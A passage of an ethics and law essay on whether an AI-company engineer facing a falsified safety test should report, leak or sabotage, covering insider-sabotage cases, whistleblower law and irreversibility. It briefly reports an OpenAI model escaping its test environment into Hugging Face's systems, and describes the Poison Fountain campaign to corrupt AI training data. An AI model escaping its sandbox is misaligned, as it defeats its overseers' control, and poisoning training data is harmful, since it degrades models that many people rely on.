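Most of the real cases have little to do with preventing harm. Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton, a power management firm. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, Lu began sabotaging its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. When the company put him on leave in September 2019, code he had planted locked out thousands of users around the world. He had also deleted colleagues' files. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the Justice Department, a jury convicted Lu in March 2025 and a judge sentenced him in August to four years in prison, with the amount he must repay to be decided later. On these facts his case does not meet the first premise,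 because he wasn't protecting anyone.

In the best-known case at an AI developer, the motive is in dispute. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. TechNode (2024) reported that the company accused him of tampering with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were shared out. Social media posts put the damage as high as $10 million, according to Fortune (2024). ByteDance said the larger rumours were seriously exaggerated and its official projects were unaffected, but it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

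In October 2026 Tian said that another intern kept stopping colleagues' programs, that the team's leader did nothing about it, and that he had therefore stopped that intern's programs about five times in ten days. *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that he called his actions a "vigilante act" and admitted that he had behaved badly.

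This is a defence-of-others argument, and it is weak even if Tian's account is true. The threat was only lost research time. Complaints to one team leader had failed, but a company of ByteDance's size has other people to complain to. His fifth premise is the strongest, because an intern who stops other people's programs has little ground to object when someone stops his.

Former colleagues reject most of this account. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document, which three of them backed by name, saying that the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, including a large effort to build a video generator. They say Tian also took part in the meetings where the team tried to find the problem. If so, he was helping to direct the search for a fault he had caused, and the people who lost those months had not stopped anyone's programs. In 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*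 (2026), unnamed ByteDance insiders also say he had earlier denied responsibility and blamed other interns.

A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Tian said he thought the award was fair. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company.

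Another Chinese engineer, surnamed Wang, fared much worse. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that he deleted another team's files at his company in September 2024, including AI models and their training data. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it, and the team's projects came to a halt. A Beijing court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed in June 2026. The report gives no motive, so he may not have acted on a grievance.

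### Protest and fear of AI

In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the maintainer of a free software component called node-ipc released versions that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Many other programs relied on the component, so people could have it on their machines without knowing it. Later versions only left an anti-war message. The security company Snyk publicised the changes, and other developers hurried to remove or replace the affected versions. No prosecution seems to have followed.

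The threat in this case was extremely grave, but wiping strangers' files had almost no chance of stopping the invasion. Living in Russia or Belarus doesn't make a person responsible for the invasion, and opponents of the war lived there too. The maintainer also had a milder way to protest, as his later versions showed.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that appeared in January 2026, comes closest to sabotage out of fear of AI. It asked people who run websites to feed corrupted data to the programs that collect training text for AI companies. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* described the organisers as industry insiders, citing an anonymous source who reportedly worked for a major American technology company involved in the AI boom. A commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, summed up the campaign's website as "AI is a threat, and here is how we push back".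 Another commenter argued that making AI worse for a while would buy time for more effective action.

Nobody seems to have shown that the campaign damaged any particular model, and no legal case against it is publicly known. Some commenters expected it mainly to make AI companies spend more on cleaning their data. Any website owner could do what the organisers asked without inside access, so on the narrow definition this is an attack from outside, even if the organisers work at AI companies. It also has a weakness as a safety measure, because training on bad data might make a model less reliable without making it less dangerous.

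No AI company employee has been publicly documented sabotaging the company's work to make AI safer, though plenty of AI workers have been frightened enough to email executives, sign open letters, talk to reporters or resign. There could be cases that nobody has noticed, because covert sabotage is meant to look like an accident, and a company that did notice one might keep it quiet.

### When the saboteur is a state

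Some people who would be appalled by sabotage by their own staff take sabotage between governments seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes it as a deterrent. The paper calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference or cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres. The threat is meant to stop any state from trying.

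Deterrence only works if the other side knows beforehand about the threat and what would trigger it. The engineer's sabotage works only if nobody expects it, so it can't deter her company from anything. A government can also negotiate and call off an attack in return for concessions, and it may face retaliation or a hostile legislature if it has misjudged the danger. The engineer can't offer her employer such a bargain while she stays hidden.

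The contrast is less sharp in practice, because governments often hide their sabotage too. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility. A state might also recruit an employee at a rival state's AI company to carry out sabotage. She would be deceiving her colleagues as much as the engineer does, and the government could deny knowing her.

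## How the law treats the three acts

The engineer could well face a judge, though a government that sabotages a rival's AI project may never do so, and this gives her a practical reason to ask what the law allows. Several laws protect her if she takes the test results to an official, but few do if she takes them to a newspaper. If she breaks the launch system, she commits a crime and has hardly any defence.

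Even the protection for reporting is limited. Whistleblower laws mainly prohibit employers from punishing people for reporting. They usually protect a person who turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief, but they rarely require anyone to act on the report.

### Reporting in California

If the engineer works in California, state law protects them when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds rules for companies that train the largest AI models. The biggest of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

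According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a breach of these rules, including ignoring the framework, misleading the public about it, or failing to tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The statute, as published on FindLaw, lets a covered employee report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her own manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

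It isn't clear whether the engineer is a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. The bigger problem is that SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and her test measured whether the model would help a person break into a network. If the executives had read the failed result and launched anyway, she would probably have no protection for reporting the danger, however many networks were at risk.

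If the company's published framework requires the model to pass the test, launching it on the basis of the altered figure probably breaches the framework, and any employee may report that breach. She therefore has better legal protection for reporting the altered figure than for reporting that the model is dangerous.

If the company dismisses her for a protected report, she can sue. Once she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is a small sum for a company with over $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. This partly addresses the problem OpenAI's staff described, that warnings stopped with the executives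 who received them.

### Reporting in the European Union

An engineer in Paris would rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, which each member state has to put into its own law. The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders and former staff. They may report breaches of EU law in listed fields either inside the organisation or directly to a public authority, though the directive encourages them to start inside.

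Since 2 August 2026, the directive's protection against retaliation has automatically covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. On the same date, the EU's AI Office began enforcing the act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including "cyber offence". The Parisian engineer could therefore plausibly report the failed hacking test as a sign of lawbreaking, even if nobody had altered the figure.

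She could do so anonymously, in any EU language, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a developer the AI Office supervises. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. The launch is eight days away, so the engineer might get only the confirmation before then.

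### A federal bill and the trade secrets exception

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues proposed a broader rule for the whole United States in the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress or managers. An employer that retaliated would have to give the person her job back and pay her twice her lost wages, and no employment contract could take these rights away.

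This bill would cover the engineer much better than SB 53 does, but it was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argued for strengthening it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. She can't rely on either version unless Congress passes it.

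The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that sharing it with competitors, the media or the public remains illegal. They also think the result of a safety test may not be a trade secret, even if the method is.

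This immunity doesn't excuse someone who broke into a system to get the file. It also doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an American employee who sent trade secrets to the AI Office in Brussels couldn't use it. But the provision for lawyers is useful, because the engineer can show a lawyer both versions of the result and find out which laws apply before she tells an official anything. Many employees probably don't know this. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI worker who had never heard of a government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

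Even good legal protection can be slow. John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, prompted an official investigation that took nearly four years. Grassley's bill would let a whistleblower go to federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided the complaint within 180 days.

### Leaks to the public

American protection for company employees mostly stops at officials and managers. European law goes further. Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive, *Public disclosures*, protects a person who goes public if any one of these conditions holds:

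- she reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to fear retaliation if she goes to an authority, or to think that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone could destroy the evidence.

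These conditions are close to De George's and Delmas's, with a clearer exception for emergencies. With eight days left, the Parisian engineer would probably have to rely on that exception and persuade a court that the model was dangerous enough. The directive protects only disclosures she reasonably believed were necessary to reveal the breach, so it might cover the two test results but would almost never cover the model's weights.

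The European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU and hears cases against 46 countries, has developed a separate test. Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office dismissed the head of its press office, Iacob Guja, after he gave a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that a senior politician was pressing prosecutors to drop a case against police officers. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court found that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression and set out six criteria for such cases.

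In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) the court applied them to a private company's secrets. Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC and gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The tax arrangements were legal. A Luxembourg court fined Halet €1,000, but the Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, ruled for him by twelve votes to five. It held that the public can have an interest in lawful but reprehensible conduct, and even in information that contributes to a debate about whether a practice is harmful, though this interest is usually strongest when someone has broken the law. It also told national courts to weigh the harm to everyone the disclosure affects, including PwC's clients, and not only to the employer.

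Suppose the engineer worked in a country under the court's authority and either gave a newspaper a short memo with both versions of the test result or posted the model's weights online.

| What the court considers | Memo to a newspaper | Weights posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she had another effective channel | Uncertain, since a regulator could demand the files but perhaps not within eight days | Almost certainly, since a regulator could test the model on the company's computers |
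| Public interest in the information | Strong, because of the danger and the apparent falsification | Little beyond what the memo already provides |
| Authenticity | Both files are genuine, but she should check for an innocent explanation | The file is genuine |
| Harm from the disclosure | Mostly to the company's reputation, and perhaps to an innocent colleague | Grave, both to the company and to anyone a misuser attacks |
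| Good faith | Likely, if she wants to stop the launch and expects no gain | Possibly the same |
| Severity of the penalty | Prison would be very hard to justify, and dismissal might be | The court could accept a much heavier penalty |

She would have a good chance of winning a case about the memo and very little chance of winning one about the weights, though her motive might be the same in both. The court weighs the criteria together without a formula, so a lawyer couldn't promise her either result. The penalty is a poor guide to what she should do, because her employer or the state chooses it after she has acted.

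A whistleblower who wins in court may still lose her job. Guja's employer took him back after the judgment but dismissed him again within days. He won a case over the second dismissal ten years after his first victory.

### Sabotage and the necessity defence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by sending code or a command. In practice, nearly any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage includes making a system or its data unavailable, so the engineer could commit the crime without destroying any files. If the losses reach $5,000 within a year, a first offender faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors used this law against Davis Lu.

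In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. Similarly, the engineer does not break that ban by opening a log her job lets her open, whatever her reasons. But her permission to use a launch system does not allow her to damage it, which falls under a separate part of the act. Whistleblower laws would not protect her either, since they cover giving information to others, not acting on it herself.

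She could try to argue necessity, the defence that she broke the law to prevent something worse. American courts generally require a defendant to show that:

1. she chose the lesser of two evils;
2. the harm she wanted to prevent was imminent;
3. she reasonably expected her act to prevent it directly;
4. she had no legal alternative.

These defences resemble the moral argument from defence of others, but courts apply them strictly. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the necessity defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The court held that the protest could not by itself stop the policy and that the protesters could have turned to Congress instead. In 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may accept a necessity defence at all when Congress has not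 provided one.

Some state courts have been more willing to allow the defence. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington State ruled that Ken Ward, a climate activist who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, should have been allowed to present it to a jury. Two years later the state's highest court ruled that a pastor who had blocked a railway used by coal and oil trains could not use the defence, because he had reasonable legal alternatives.

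The engineer would almost certainly fail that requirement, because she could have gone to the Attorney General, a federal agency or a lawyer. Each new reporting channel that legislators create makes sabotage harder to excuse, which seems right as long as the channels work. If they don't, a court may still count her failure to use them against her, but that failure need not count against her morally.

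The engineer who blocks a lethal hospital system the night before a regulator can act has a much better case. The harm is imminent, her act prevents it directly, and no official can help in time, but a strict court might still convict her.

### Dangers that break no law

Reckless conduct can be legal, especially in a new industry. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and then reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had warned an official beforehand that a model might escape. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. New York is an exception, and its law covers reports of a serious danger to even one person, whereas LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough under SB 53.

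Employees such as Haugen have tried to get round this by arguing that their company misled investors, but that works only if the company said something false. Wilson and colleagues note that staff at a company that built dangerous models but made no safety promises would have nothing to report. This protection is strongest at companies that promise the most, and the public may have more to fear from companies that promise less. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though they write it themselves.

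There are reasonable arguments for protecting only reports of lawbreaking. A court can more easily check whether a company broke a rule than whether a model was too dangerous, and officials can usually act only when they have a rule to enforce. Even under SB 53, the Attorney General has no clear power to step in when a covered employee reports a lawful danger. Companies may also fear that employees will call every disagreement about policy a danger. Sayidali and colleagues answer that a law for federal government employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. This seems a good answer to the worry about vagueness, but protecting these reports wouldn't give regulators any new power to act on them. Legislators would have to grant that power separately.

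None of this changes the moral argument, in which lawbreaking matters mainly as a sign of something else, such as danger or deceit.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

Private evaluators may be among the least harmful recipients the engineer could choose, but they are not listed in SB 53, the federal bill or the trade secrets exception. The EU directive covers reports inside an organisation, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public, but a confidential conversation with a private evaluator doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Unless the company has allowed the conversation, she may have less legal protection than if she went to an official who understood much less about AI.

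Even whether someone had permission may be disputed, as it was in the OpenAI dismissals. Evaluators' staff are also exposed. According to LawAI, SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. A company could stop hiring a firm that had reported it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended clear protections for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53 delivered only part of this.

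Legislators have some reason to be cautious about protecting disclosures to evaluators. An official has legal duties and answers to the public, while anyone can call himself an evaluator. A law could protect only disclosures to approved organisations with good security and no commercial stake in the result.

Companies may soon bring in more outsiders themselves. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is keeping its commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that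 the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

An auditor could be the recipient the engineer needs, because it would have access to the original test log and understand it. But the published commitments don't give employees the right to approach the auditor, and they don't protect those who do. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. If the company lets staff speak freely to the auditor, and the auditor can take serious findings to the board or a regulator, this could resolve many cases like hers before anyone thinks of leaking.

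### Why legality is only evidence

The engineer should take the law seriously as evidence about what is right. Legislators and judges have heard from people she will never meet, including some hurt by false accusations and careless leaks. They favor reports to officials over leaks to newspapers, and leaks over sabotage, and the moral arguments broadly support that order. Deferring to institutions can also guard against one person's mistake. In a fairly democratic country, she has some reason to obey rules that other people obey even when they disagree with them.

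But some legal lines are the result of bargaining. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists, among the changes to the bill, the removal of contractors from its whistleblower protections and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A contractor who opened the same log would have much the same moral reasons to report it as the engineer, but less protection. The law can also protect an employee who should not have made a report. He might have reasonable grounds for an accusation but make it out of spite, without asking the colleague a quick question that would have cleared it up.

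Judges also disagree about the same act. Luxembourg's courts convicted Halet, and a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the result before he won in 2023, though the merits of his disclosure had not changed.

If the law forbids an engineer's plan, she can start by asking what the law protects. Giving a careful evaluator a memo about a failed test, in confidence, hardly threatens the investment that trade secret law protects, so the legal risk is little guide to whether sending it would be wrong. Posting the model's weights would destroy much of what that law protects and also endanger people it was not written to protect.

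## Whether the act can be undone and whom it harms

A court can order the company to take the engineer back if it wrongly dismisses her for making a report, and can order her to pay for the damage if she breaks the launch system. But no court can make readers forget a name in a leaked file or ensure that every copy of a leaked model is deleted. If she turns out to be wrong about the test, it matters a lot how much of the damage people can repair and who has suffered it.

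### Three ways to undo a mistake

Every act is irreversible in the sense that lost time can't be recovered. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never have the afternoon back. Likewise, if a launch goes ahead a week late, that week is lost for good. This sense of "irreversible" therefore can't help anyone choose between acts.

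It is more useful to ask whether people can restore the earlier state, correct a false belief, or compensate whoever lost out than to ask whether the act can be undone. For example, a technician can restore a deleted file, a newspaper can correct its readers' belief by printing a retraction, and an employer can compensate a worker it wrongly dismissed. Sometimes only one of these remedies is possible.

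Suppose the engineer acts and then learns that a colleague had an innocent reason for changing the figure. If she has only sent a confidential report to a regulator, she can send the explanation to the same official, who can close the file. Hardly anyone else needs to hear about it, but the colleague may be warier of her afterwards. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that irreversibility comes in degrees, and gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A new forest may later grow there and look much like the old one, but its ecology will be different. Similarly, two colleagues who have made up after an accusation may seem to get along as before but be warier of each other.

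Once a worker leaks a memo to the press, the company can't make it secret again. It can publish a correction, but some people who read the accusation will never read the correction. A correction also doesn't help when the harm comes from true information, such as a customer's name or a weakness in the company's security.

If an engineer has released a model's weights, she can't recall the copies, just as Meta couldn't recall copies of LLaMA's, and a correction won't remove them. Compensating the victims would also be hard. She would have to find the people whom strangers had attacked with the model, and many of them would never learn which tool the attacker had used. Even if she found them, she probably couldn't pay them.

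By contrast, technicians can restore a broken launch system if the company has a backup of the software and its settings. The engineer's colleagues may still believe the failure was an accident, and only she or an investigator can correct that. The company can at least add up the repair bills and lost sales and ask her for the money.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what can be done isn't enough. In his earlier paper, Sunstein treats the extinction of a species as a different kind of loss from losing money, though not an infinitely bad one. A payment can make up for a company's loss of a week's sales, but it can't return everything lost by someone who has to leave her country because of a leaked file.

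### Why the acts do not form a ladder

Sabotage can be easier to undo than leaking. A team with good backups might fix a sabotaged launch system in an afternoon, while a leaked list of customers stays public for ever. Ranking the acts by whether people can repair the damage can therefore give a different order from the law, which roughly treats reporting as the mildest, leaking as more serious and sabotage as the worst.

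Some attacks on AI training can also be undone. Companies usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If someone crashes the computers, the team can restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. That may still be expensive, because training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, but the team will end up with much the same model.

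Backups help only if somebody notices the damage and knows when it began. Suppose the engineer quietly corrupts the training data instead, and nobody notices for three months. Every checkpoint from those months may be affected, so the team can't rely on the latest one and has to work out which is clean. Meanwhile, managers may have cancelled a good project because its results looked poor, and a researcher may have left because her method seemed to fail. Restoring the files won't undo those decisions. Some victims also have no backups. When the maintainer of node-ipc overwrote strangers' files, anyone with only one copy of a file could have lost it.

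Leaks vary nearly as much as sabotage in how easily they can be undone. If the engineer gives a memo to one evaluator who has agreed to keep it private, the evaluator can delete it when the innocent explanation emerges. She would have to take the evaluator's word for that, but deleting the memo could bring things close to how they were before the leak. If she posts the same memo online, she could not undo the leak to that extent. Whether a leak or an act of sabotage is easier to undo therefore depends on how carefully each is done and how obvious the sabotage is.

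### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out how much it is worth to be able to undo a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and people would learn more about its consequences later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, described what he called the "irreversibility effect". Anyone who decides on today's best estimate, without allowing for what they will learn later, overvalues irreversible acts.

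The benefit a worker gets from keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. It depends on her being uncertain, the act being hard to reverse, and her having a way to learn more. The OECD notes that there is nothing to gain by waiting if the uncertainty will never go away.

An invented example shows how this works. An act has a 60 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 units, and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm worth 10 units. The person considering it has three choices:

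- **Act now, with no way back.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Wait and find out the truth, at a cost of 1.** She acts only if the act would do good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
- **Act now in a way she can undo, so that a mistake costs only 2.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2.

Acting irreversibly is worth 2, so it is better than doing nothing but much worse than waiting, which is worth 5. The reversible act is slightly better than waiting, because she avoids the loss from delay and loses only a little if she is wrong.

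The example also shows how sure she needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that the act would do good. Acting irreversibly is worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting is worth 10*p* − 1. These are equal when *p* is 0.9, so she should act irreversibly rather than wait only if she is more than 90 per cent sure. The reversible act is worth 12*p* − 2, which is better than waiting if she is more than 50 per cent sure. Different stakes would give different thresholds, but the gap between the reversible and irreversible thresholds is why an insider can reasonably send a confidential report on evidence far too weak to justify a public leak.

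None of this makes irreversible acts wrong, but they need a stronger justification than reversible ones. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the original argument against critics and quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible act may still be the right one.

Fisher and Hanemann also discuss cases in which people can learn the truth only by acting. An oil company may not know whether there is oil under the seabed until it drills, which strengthens the case for drilling at least one well. A leaker could similarly argue that other employees may have seen altered test results too and will come forward only when one case becomes public. But Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much action is needed to get the information. Releasing a memo about one test would probably be as effective at bringing out other witnesses as releasing the company's whole file server.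 The engineer's least drastic way to learn more is to ask the colleague who changed the figure why he did it.

The example fits sabotage poorly because it assumes that only mistakes get undone, whereas a company will repair its launch system even if the saboteur was right. If the few days' delay she gains is worth 2 units instead of 10, the sabotage is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so it is hardly worth doing. A competent regulator would drop the case if there was an innocent explanation and pursue it if there wasn't, so the engineer could undo a mistaken report without giving up the benefit of a correct one. A public leak can put lasting pressure on a company because the company can't take it back, but a mistaken leak does lasting damage for the same reason.

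### Waiting can be irreversible too

One objection is that the engineer has only eight days to act. After that, customers may build the model into their own products, and criminals may use it to break into networks. The company could withdraw the model later, but that would not recover patient records a hospital had already lost.

The OECD raises this problem for climate policy. A government that spends heavily on cutting emissions can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. But if it waits for better science, the warming continues, and nobody can easily reverse that either. The OECD concludes that a proper calculation has to include these "two irreversibilities". Sunstein makes the same point against people who want to "wait and learn" about the climate, arguing that acting early is sometimes the way to keep options open.

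In the example, waiting was worth 5 because the answer was sure to arrive in time. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it will come too late. Waiting is then worth only 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, the same as acting irreversibly now. If the chance is any higher, acting irreversibly now is better than waiting.

This is a good argument for a leak in a real emergency, but a better one for an early report. The reversible act is still worth 5.2 if it works before the deadline. The engineer should therefore contact the regulator on the first day, while it may still have time to act, rather than spend a week wondering whether she is certain enough to go to the press. If the regulator can do nothing before the launch, she has lost her best option and faces a much harder choice.

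The calculation also depends on the worker's own estimate of how likely she is to be right. If she is 95 per cent sure without good reason, she will conclude from the same calculation that she should act at once.

### Who else can get hurt

The engineer and the company are the two sides of the dispute. Everybody else whom the act affects is a third party, and most of them won't know that they are involved:

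- **Users** of the company's products, who may lose access to them or get a faulty version.
- **Colleagues**, who may lose work, come under suspicion, or find their private messages in a newspaper.
- **People named in files**, such as customers, job applicants and anyone who spoke to the company in confidence.
- **People who rely on a service** without using it themselves, such as the patients of a clinic that books its appointments with the company's model.
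- **Possible victims of misuse**, whom somebody may attack with a leaked model or method.

Colleagues count among the people harmed, even though they work for the company. A junior tester has no say in whether the company launches a model, and she may agree with the engineer.

A disclosure can also harm people at other organisations. Delmas accepts that distrust tends to spill over from one public agency to another, and something similar could happen in an industry. If readers learn that one AI company faked a safety test, they may stop believing another company that reports its results honestly. This loss of trust isn't all bad, since readers had little way of checking the honest company's results before. But the risk of spillover gives a leaker some reason to be precise about whose test failed and what the documents prove.

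Keeping quiet can also harm third parties. Many of the people whom criminals might attack with a leaked model are people the engineer wants to protect by stopping the launch. If the model is dangerous and she says nothing, they are the ones harmed. She should worry most about an act that puts them in more danger than the launch would, as posting the weights probably does.

### What happened after the Manning leaks

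Chelsea Manning's disclosures are a good test of how much harm a large leak does, because the American government set up a team to look for the damage and later had to describe it in court. Robert Carr, the retired brigadier general who led the team, testified at Manning's sentencing hearing in July 2013. His team had identified more than 900 Afghans in the files as potentially at risk, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*.

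Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* reports that Carr said he had never heard of anyone named in the Afghan files being killed. The Taliban claimed to have used the files to find and kill one informant, but his name wasn't in them, and the judge barred testimony about the claim as hearsay. Carr testified for the prosecution, which was seeking a long sentence and had good reason to mention any death it knew of. His testimony is therefore strong evidence that the officials looking for deaths had not found any.

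The lack of known deaths is weaker evidence that there were none. Carr's team could not find some of the people on its list. Military officials also credited their own protective efforts for the lack of known deaths. If they were right, the outcome depended partly on other people's work to limit the damage, which another leaker can't count on. In 2024 a State Department spokesperson said the department had done "an extraordinary amount of work" to get people out of harm's way before the cables came out, according to Reuters' *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims*. The spokesperson gave no examples of harm, though reporters asked repeatedly.

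The fullest public list of alleged harms comes from the attempt to extradite Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, from Britain. The High Court of Justice's *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024) records both sides' claims without deciding between them. The American government said that it had identified hundreds of people at risk and relocated some of them. It said that others had faced arrest or investigation in their own countries, and that some had "disappeared", though it couldn't prove that the leak was the reason. It also said that Osama bin Laden had obtained some of the files, but this doesn't show that he used them to hurt anyone. Assange maintained that nobody had come to any harm and that he had exposed serious wrongdoing.

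Three months later Assange pleaded guilty to one charge in an American court. The judge noted that the government had identified "no personal victim", and took this to mean that there was no known physical injury. But someone who has to leave home in a hurry is harmed even if she isn't physically injured.

Government witnesses also described damage that is harder to measure, such as conversations that never took place. Carr said that sources "quit talking to us" and that negotiations over moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay had stalled (Los Angeles Times, *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says*, 2013). Patrick Kennedy, a senior State Department official, testified that some foreign officials, business leaders, educators and journalists were still reluctant to speak freely to American diplomats more than two years after the cables appeared (Dishneau, *Witness*, 2013).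 Both men were describing damage to institutions they had served, but the claim is plausible because people who had spoken in confidence could now see their words online.

Officials do exaggerate harm, however. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, called some of the talk about it "fairly significantly overwrought". Classification is also a poor guide to whether disclosing information would be dangerous. Bellaby cites investigators in the 1970s who found that some departments had wrongly classified more than 90 per cent of their information.

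### One journalist in Ethiopia

Delmas thinks the leak of the diplomatic cables embarrassed the United States but doesn't appear to have injured it. That may be true of the country, but one of the clearest known victims of the leak was an Ethiopian.

In 2010 WikiLeaks and several newspapers released about 2,000 of the cables. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), which defends press freedom, searched them for the names of journalists who might be in danger, and WikiLeaks promptly removed the names the CPJ asked about. In 2011 WikiLeaks published more than 200,000 cables at once without removing names. The CPJ was still struggling to read them when it learned that one had caused trouble (CPJ, *In Ethiopia case, a response to WikiLeaks*, 2011).

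A US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks mentioned in passing that a reporter, Argaw Ashine, had a source inside the Ethiopian government, who had told him of a plan to arrest the editors of a critical newspaper. Officials summoned Ashine three times in ten days, and the police gave him 24 hours to name the source. He fled the country. The Committee to Protect Journalists called this the first case it had confirmed of a cable directly causing trouble for a journalist (*Ethiopian journalist ID'd in WikiLeaks cable flees country*, 2011).

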